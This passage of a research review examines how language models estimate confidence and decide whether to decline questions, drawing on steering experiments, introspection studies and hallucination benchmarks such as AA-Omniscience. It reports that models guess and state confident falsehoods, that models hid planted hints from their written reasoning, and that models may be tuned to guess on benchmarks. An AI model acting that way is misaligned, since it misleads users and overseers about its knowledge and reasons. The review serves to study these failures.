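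Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini, but Gemini's AUROC is hard to reconcile with its other reported results. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions, so the answers it rated 100 were hardly more accurate than the rest. On a single set of questions with these proportions, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three tests, but averaging is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

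Changing the rating scale had a modest effect. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the ratings captured, with 1 as the ideal. When they replaced the usual scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 20, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini, and it also rose for the other five models in this comparison. A scale of 0 to 5 did worse because it was too coarse, and so did a scale of 60 to 100, because the models kept giving ratings near the top.

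Models still preferred round numbers when the scale was unusual. When told to give a number from 3 to 38, Gemini gave ratings clearly outside the range 18% of the time. Using words instead of numbers may make little difference. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings on a numerical scale were largely consistent with their ratings on a scale of phrases such as "to a large extent".

### How a model produces its rating

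When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it could be making up the number when asked or drawing on an earlier assessment. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such an assessment inside Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Each position in the text a language model processes can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The line break after the answer came before the request for a rating, so any assessment there could not be a response to that request.

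In one experiment, the researchers copied the internal activity at this line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between answers with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift in the rating.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the model from using certain earlier parts of the text at the position where it states its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position. With a short prompt, blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for a rating. They found similar signs of a stored assessment in two other models,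 one of them a reasoning model.

The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activity after the answer explained 38%. Despite this additional information, the ratings were no better at detecting errors than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

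The confidence that smaller models state leaves out much of their internal information about whether their answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity predicted correctness on the same questions with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

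### Which score separates right from wrong answers best

Token probability is the best-supported measure of confidence for multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared it with verbal confidence in four models on two difficult tests. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. Verbal confidence was also a better predictor of whether a model would later withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right.

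For answers in full sentences, agreement in meaning ranks first, followed by P(True) and token probability, which are about equal. The main evidence is a 2024 test by Farquhar and colleagues on models that are now old. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also favors agreement in meaning over token probability for long scientific answers. Verbal confidence ranks last overall on this evidence, but it is often the only score available from a single request to a commercial model.

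The results for verbal confidence conflict. Tian and colleagues favored it, but they mainly measured calibration, and they compared verbal confidence with agreement among sampled answers, not with token probabilities. Dai and Wang reported AUROC figures from 0.74 to 0.88, much higher than Kumaran's, but they used different models and some easier questions. The problem with Gemini's figures also makes the size of the difference uncertain.

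The ranking of these confidence measures is also unsettled for reasoning models. Verbal confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons. This is probably because a reasoning model reaches its answer while writing out its working, so the probability of the final letter reflects little of the earlier uncertainty. Agreement among complete attempts would capture more of that uncertainty, but ten attempts would require the model to write out its working ten times.

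## Whether language models use their confidence when they decline to answer

A confidence score extracted from a language model does not necessarily affect what the model does. GPT-4o's token probabilities might be higher for its right answers than its wrong ones, even if it declines questions for other reasons, such as an unusual topic or general caution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence drives the decision to decline. They first measured each model's confidence when it could not decline, then let it decline freely, altered its internal activity, and finally gave it explicit confidence thresholds.

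### Offering a model a way out

The main test used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The wrong options ranged from plausible to absurd. For a question about who won a computing prize, the three wrong options were another researcher, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model at the center of the study, answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an option. Its confidence score was the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. The best temperature was 4.1, which means the raw probabilities were far too high. The researchers measured confidence before the model could decline because an option to decline takes probability away from the other four. A low score measured later could simply reflect a decision to decline.

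They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time, answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so it was right on 69.1% of those it answered. It declined more often where its earlier confidence had been low. The researchers described this with a logistic curve, the same function that Watson used:

chance of declining = 1 / (1 + e^((confidence − threshold) / width)).

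For GPT-4o, the threshold was about 0.77 and the width about 0.2. The width measures how gradually the model shifts from declining to answering as its confidence rises. With a width close to 0, the model would decline every question below the threshold and answer every question above it. With a width of 0.2, it declines about 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.57, half the time at 0.77, and 27% of the time at 0.97.

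Nobody told GPT-4o to use 77%. That figure is less certain than the gradual slope, because the published coefficients for a curve fitted to confidence alone give a halfway point of 56% (2.746 / 4.871).

### How much of the decision confidence explains

Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other possible reasons for declining. They measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also measured how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and summarized the question's meaning in ten numbers. When they put all the predictors in one statistical model, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

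Confidence still left most of the decision whether to decline unexplained. Its pseudo-R-squared was 0.106, where 0 means a predictor does no better than the average rate of declining and 1 means it predicts every decision with certainty. Pseudo-R-squared tends to be lower than the share of variance explained, but adding all the other predictors raised it only to 0.139.

The tenfold lead also partly reflects how weak the other measures were. The Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of the questions, and the ten numbers used to represent the questions' meaning captured only 23% of its variation. The comparison makes it unlikely that GPT-4o declined mainly because of a question's topic or general difficulty, but it can't rule out an unmeasured influence.

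The instructions probably influenced the results too. They included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and advice to play safe, although every question had a correct option. In a follow-up, Kumaran showed models their own earlier answers and asked whether to give them to a user or withhold them. GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its answers after a similar warning and 34.6% without it. The link between confidence and declining held with both wordings, but the warning accounted for much of the high rate of declining.

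The study's conclusions also cover only models that decline reasonably often. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, which left little variation in refusals for confidence to explain.

### What a strict threshold would have achieved

GPT-4o declined to answer more than half the questions, which raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. The estimate below shows how well it would have done if it had answered the same number of questions but always chosen those with the highest confidence scores. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the AUROC measured on these questions, which was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.63 for Gemma 3, 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Qwen.

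| Model | Right when forced to answer | Declined | Right among answered | Estimate for a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

When the models decided for themselves whether to answer, they achieved about 30% to 50% of the improvement that a strict confidence threshold would have brought. With such a threshold, GPT-4o could have answered about 87% of the questions, twice as many as it did, at the same 69% accuracy.

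The shortfall may be even larger. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.90 on the separate questions that the researchers used to fit the temperature. With that AUROC, about 94% of its answers would have been right if it had followed a strict threshold at the same coverage.

These figures are rough because the models sometimes changed their answers when the fifth option appeared. GPT-4o's original choice remained the most probable of the four real options on 82% of questions. The models also were not asked to maximize accuracy at a fixed coverage. Still, an operator who can read the token probabilities would do better to apply a threshold to them than to let these models decide when to decline, at least on multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning.

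### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between low confidence and declining doesn't show that one causes the other. A better test is to change a model's confidence and see whether its decision changes. Kumaran and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 using activation steering, which requires access to a model's internal workings.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. It represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running, without retraining it.

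1. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt for questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly.
2. They picked 25 questions on which the best answer was much more probable than declining, and 25 on which the two were close.
3. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from low confidence to high confidence.
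4. For each new question, they added a small multiple of this direction at one layer to raise confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence. The remaining layers then ran as usual.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (2, 5, 1) for the first group and (1, 5, 3) for the second. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (1, 0, −2). Adding a tenth of it to a new question's activations raises the first number by 0.1, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.2.

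Without steering, Gemma 3 declined about 28% of the 500 test questions. Steering it most strongly toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it most strongly toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering. Steering therefore strongly affected how often the model answered, but it made the model almost as likely to decline a question it would have got right as one it would have got wrong.

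The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate changes that could have produced it. Steering might have moved probability from declining to the real answers. It might also have changed the model's rule for declining, so that it declined more or less often at the same confidence. The analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26.2% to the change in the rule.

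The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma 3 always picked its most probable option, so shifting probability away from declining is almost the same thing as making it decline less often. The steering direction has a related problem. The researchers built it by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of declining, so it may have pushed the model toward or away from declining directly, without changing how likely an answer seemed to be right.

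Kumaran's follow-up largely avoids this problem. He recorded activations in a newer model, Gemma 4, just after it had answered and before the prompt mentioned withholding anything. He derived one direction from the model's verbal confidence and another from its token probabilities, then removed the part that each shared with the other. Shifting the activations along either direction changed how often Gemma 4 withheld its answers. Lowering verbal confidence had a clearer effect than raising it, probably because the model already withheld only about 15% of its answers. This is stronger evidence that an internal state related to confidence helps to cause the decision, though it comes from one model and 200 test questions.

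### Following a threshold in the instructions

In the last stage, the researchers instructed the models to estimate their confidence silently and to answer only if it exceeded a stated percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Higher thresholds led to more refusals, and the confidence measured in the first stage still predicted which questions a model would decline. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the model's own confidence had effects of about the same size.

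The models did not apply the thresholds accurately. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold reached its confidence. GPT-4o instead had a switching point of

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with everything in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives about 46%. GPT-4o would therefore decline half the time if told to answer only when more than 46% confident, even though its measured confidence was well above that.

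The next table gives the same quantity for all four models. The width again measures how gradually a model switches, here in percentage points.

| Model | Switching point at 80% confidence | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact obedience | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 31 |
| Gemma 3 | 54% | 17 |
| Qwen | 67% | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 39 |

DeepSeek came closest to the right switching point but was the least consistent. When it was 80% confident and the stated threshold was 40%, it would still decline to answer about 29% of the time.

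Accuracy improved slowly as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, each 10-point increase in the threshold added about 1.1 percentage points to its accuracy on the questions it answered, or about 11 points over the whole range from 0 to 100. If its accuracy started near the 64% it achieved when forced to answer, it would reach only about 75%. With a calibrated score and a strict threshold of 90%, at least 90% of the answers would be right.

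How closely a model followed the threshold also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma 3 decline every question at a threshold of 100%. This let them study how confidence and the threshold interact, but it makes Gemma 3 appear to follow the threshold more closely than it would with an ordinary prompt.

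### Readiness to commit to an answer

The models' verbal confidence may help to explain why they were so poor at choosing which questions to decline. GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.75 for token probability. Yet the two scores predicted about equally well which questions it would decline. Combined with the other predictors, verbal confidence gave a pseudo-R-squared of 0.148 and token probability gave 0.153. Using both raised it to 0.215, so each contained information about the decision that the other lacked. Kumaran and colleagues found that both scores contributed independently in all four models.

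Kumaran's follow-up found that verbal confidence predicts whether a model will withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, and examined what this extra information was about. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 across eight models, but a simple decision rule could produce such a gap. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly, even if they are only rough estimates of whether it is right.

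To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for. If the remainder were only random error, it would predict nothing. In the models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder predicted withholding (median AUROC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). He concluded that verbal confidence partly measures how ready a model is to commit to its answer.

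Gemma 4's internal activity showed the same separation. A simple classifier that used the model's activations just after it answered could predict whether it would later withhold the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Gemma 4 seems to have largely settled whether it would withhold an answer before it was told that it could.

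Readiness to commit and correctness are somewhat related. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions each. In all 16 cases, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. When a model declines, that is therefore some evidence that it would have been wrong, though the evidence can be weak.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

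These experiments show that confidence influences refusals but reveal little about the steps inside the model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a particular athlete or the topic of sports. They followed how these features strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces its next word.

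When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku did not recognize the name and declined to answer. Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in the model that seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppressed these features, and it replied "Basketball".

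Programs with a confidence check usually produce an answer first and then test whether to withhold it, as the digit reader does. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead declines by default and answers only if the refusal is suppressed. Its score is roughly how strongly it recognizes the subject, and its threshold is the amount of recognition needed to suppress the refusal. Training set that threshold without anyone choosing a number.

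The researchers tested this account by altering the features. When they turned up the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they turned those features down for Michael Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes worked only when they were very strong. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

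A model may recognize a name without being able to answer a question about it, and this can lead it to invent facts. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The features for a known name were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. It then gave a plausible title from his field. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson.

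Karpathy's case is a failure of metaknowledge. A model can recognize a person without knowing what that person wrote, but the circuit treated recognition as evidence of that knowledge.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had earlier found a similar mechanism in another model. It identified directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished known subjects from unknown ones. Steering the activity along these directions could make the model refuse questions about subjects it knew or invent details about subjects it didn't. The directions were found in a version of the model without chat training, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model could already distinguish known from unknown subjects before chat training, and that the training linked this distinction to refusal.

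That familiarity does not depend on the model having its facts right. In Arabic, the small model Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that steering worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones. Like semantic entropy, a check based on familiarity misses mistakes that a model has learned thoroughly.

### Self-monitoring or a by-product of answering

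Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a model monitoring itself. On the simpler view, declining is just one of the options the model gathers evidence for when it answers, and the model chooses it when the evidence for the others is weak. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this all happens at the object level. The familiar-name circuit fits this view too. The Anthropic researchers were unsure whether the circuit reflected a deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge or just a plausible guess based on the name.

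Kumaran and colleagues argue that the by-product view is incomplete because verbal confidence adds information that the answer probabilities lack. They also found that Gemma 3's activity just before a forced answer helped predict whether it would later decline, even after they accounted for verbal confidence and the probabilities of all four options. They describe their results as consistent with a separate process of self-evaluation but not as proof of one.

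This additional signal, whatever it is, did not help Gemma 3 recognize its mistakes. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the same activity whether an answer was right. After they controlled for the two confidence scores, the classifier's predictions were no better than chance at identifying which questions the model would decline (AUROC 0.51). The evidence therefore suggests that the simplest by-product view is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the model draws on private knowledge of whether it is right.

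This question is part of a wider dispute about introspection, which here means access to one's own internal states that an outside observer lacks. A model can judge its answers fairly well without such access. For example, it might rate a question as hard because the topic is obscure, and another model could do the same by reading the question. The useful test is therefore whether a model can judge itself better than a similar model can judge it.

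Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activity as it read the question or another model's. Overall, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's well.

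The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activity did, and this advantage appeared for all three models on all three sets. It still didn't appear on mathematical problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model's activity reflects whether it has retrieved a particular fact from memory, which another model's activity can't show. An older experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, with two models trained on different text, also found a small difference of this kind.

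Other evidence for introspection comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own choices in hypothetical situations rather than whether their answers were correct. According to Ashuach and colleagues, the models did this better than other models trained on the same behavior, though mostly in simple settings.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used activation steering to plant an idea in a model's activity and then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. To plant the idea of capital letters, for example, he subtracted the activity for an ordinary prompt from the activity for one written in capitals, and added the difference while the model processed the question. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could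 have inferred the idea. Opus 4 and 4.1 passed this test about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 study of the same ability, the model reads in its prompt that only half the trials contain an injected thought, so a model that always reported one would often be wrong.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to checking an answer. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the idea of bread in the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have compared the word in its reply with a trace of what it had been about to write.

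Lindsey sets four requirements for genuine introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, rather than just say a related word because of it. He had only indirect evidence that models met the last requirement. He also stresses that the models usually failed and that planted ideas are unlike anything that occurs in ordinary use. His results show that some models can sometimes detect their own internal states, but detecting a planted idea is a different skill from recognizing that one doesn't know a fact.

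The main opposing evidence comes from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which asked models for judgments about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models gave the sentences. If the models had introspected, their judgments should have matched their own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. Both results can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while the models in this study had no such training.

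A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed. It also describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints to choose their answers but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time. A model that says it declined because it was unsure may therefore be wrong about the reason, even if a signal related to confidence did influence the decision.

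## Tests that penalise wrong answers, and how current models score

A language model's readiness to commit to an answer depends largely on its training, which developers judge by scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward models for guessing. They use "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement. For example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

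### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

False statements begin in a model's initial training, when it learns to imitate a large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model has to memorize each one. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

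The proof uses the model to judge whether statements are true. A statement is judged true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and the model is tested on an even mix of true and false statements. The rate at which the model produces false statements when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. A model that can't recognise a false birthday will therefore also produce false birthdays, even if its training text contained no errors.

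Later training could teach a model to avoid these mistakes by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are graded. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats not answering whenever p is above 0. In the cost formula, the loss L is 0, so the threshold is also 0.

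Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first declines to answer and the second guesses, getting 4 right. A test that counts only correct answers gives the second model 64 points and the first 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers. A developer who chose by score would release the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten leading benchmarks assign points. These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but under its instructions an admission of uncertainty could score lower than an answer containing some false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will achieve little, and that the main benchmarks have to change.

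### Printing a confidence target

Their proposal is to print a confidence target, t, in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. They also state the points: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

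which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. This is the cost formula in reverse, since it starts from the threshold and works out the penalty.

Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The preprint mistakenly lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a target of two-thirds. The table shows the average points from answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 0.5, penalty 1 | Target 0.75, penalty 3 | Target 0.9, penalty 9 |
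|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a stated confidence target, a model has to guess the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers as often as it should under a penalty of 1 would answer too often under a penalty of 9. By setting several targets, an examiner can check whether the same model gives fewer and more accurate answers as the target t rises, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. The check uses only the model's answers and refusals, so the model never has to state its confidence as a percentage.

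### Objections to the grading argument

The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but not that benchmark scores are what makes models guess. Developers can evidently resist the incentive. *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) is a test of guessing published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In that test, the three models that guessed least were all Anthropic's, although buyers compare them with other models on the same benchmarks. A developer could also tell a model to guess during a benchmark and let it decline in ordinary use. The grading argument is therefore better evidence that developers are under pressure than of how far any of them has given in.

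Another objection is that some failed attempts do little harm. Artificial Analysis itself accepts that an attempt that might not work can be useful in programming, though it says made-up facts are never useful. If a programmer tests every proposed change, a bad one wastes a few minutes. Grading without a penalty may therefore be about right for a benchmark such as SWE-bench, but not for agents that take irreversible actions.

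A penalty also can't help a model recognise which of its answers are wrong. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o followed explicit confidence thresholds only loosely. Stating a confidence target in the test would have lowered GPT-4o's score without improving its judgment. But a test that exposes this weakness gives developers a reason to fix it, which ordinary grading does not.

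Critics can also call any penalty arbitrary, including the penalty of 0 in ordinary grading, which few users would choose for medical or legal questions. Printing several targets avoids having to pick one.

### A benchmark with an equal penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built its test. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a number, and the model being tested can't search the web. The model is told to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it isn't told how much better.

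Another language model then sorts the answers into four grades. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The overall score, called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and unattempted questions score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is 0.5.

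A model that never answered would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results. Jackson and colleagues see this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. That would lower the implied threshold to 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third, so a model could gain points with almost two false answers for every true one. Ranking a model that never answers fourth seems fair if a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, because nearly all the models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

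### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to get right, so the rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. Selective risk instead divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given.

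A model's hallucination rate can get worse when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If a later version learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and nothing else changes, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%. It makes no additional mistakes, its Omniscience Index rises from 10 to 30, and its selective risk falls from 43% to 33%.

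Other organizations use the name "hallucination rate" for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on AA-Omniscience. These figures don't contradict each other because they come from different tests, but a buyer who saw only one could easily misjudge the model.

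### From the first results to December 2026

Only three models scored above 0 in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which implies a score of about −10. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, yet it scored higher than GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26%.

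In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy, along with the 600 that the company had published. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new one, so comparing new scores with those from 2025 probably understates the improvement.

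In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first. At its maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 67 and answered 79% of questions correctly. The table compares it with the benchmark's first leader. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the percentages for Fable 5.2 are approximate because its published scores are rounded.

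| Per 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 79 |
| Wrong | 31 | 12 |
| Partly right or declined | 33 | 9 |
| Index | 5 | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | about 57% |
| Wrong among right and wrong answers | 46% | about 13% |

The newer model gives far fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is higher. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The newer model has few of these, but it answers more than half of them wrongly instead of declining. Users will therefore see fewer false statements than a year ago when they ask ordinary questions, but they are no safer when they ask about a subject the model doesn't know.

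Fable 5.2's score is for a combination of models, because another model can take over some questions in its entry. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B was third, at 8%. Its name suggests a very small model, which probably knew few of the answers, but a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing many answers. Gemini 4 Carbon scored below 64, the third-highest score, so with a hallucination rate of 4% it can have been right on at most about 66% of the questions. Whether it or Fable 5.2 is the better choice depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The next table assumes that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 60%, which would mean 1.6 wrong answers per hundred questions.

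| Penalty for a wrong answer | Implied threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if right on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 | 46 |

First place on the published list thus depends on the equal penalty. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would be ahead even if it had answered only 10% of the questions correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a larger penalty.

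Guessing declined slowly in OpenAI's models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI when it was published in September 2025. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, still had a hallucination rate of 92% on the older version of the test. Astra lowered the rate to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that Astra guesses less, since greater knowledge alone tends to raise the rate.

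Changes in the other direction are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 7 points, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The article attributes the rise to Opus 5 answering more often when uncertain. That may be right, but the rate would also rise if Opus 5 had learned the answers to questions that Opus 4.8 declined.

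Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to penalise wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis has at least moved AA-Omniscience into its own. The test counts for 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Accuracy contributes 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. Another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam in which models are asked for a confidence score but earn points only for right answers.

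The two weights for AA-Omniscience can work against each other. A model that gets 79 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × 9/21 = 2.14 for not hallucinating, a total of 10.04. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, it earns 8.0 and 5 × 8/20 = 2.00, a total of 10.00. The extra right answer slightly lowers its total. Using the Omniscience Index itself would avoid this problem.

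### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a right answer, so a model with perfect knowledge would never need to decline. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), instead tests whether models recognize questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. It combines 20 datasets and covers five kinds of question, illustrated here with invented examples.

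- The answer is unknown, as with who will win an election in 2060.
- The question leaves out a necessary detail, such as the starting point of a journey.
- The question rests on a false premise, for example by asking when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize.
- The answer is a matter of taste, as with the best novel ever written.
- The model's information may be out of date, as with the current holder of a sports title.

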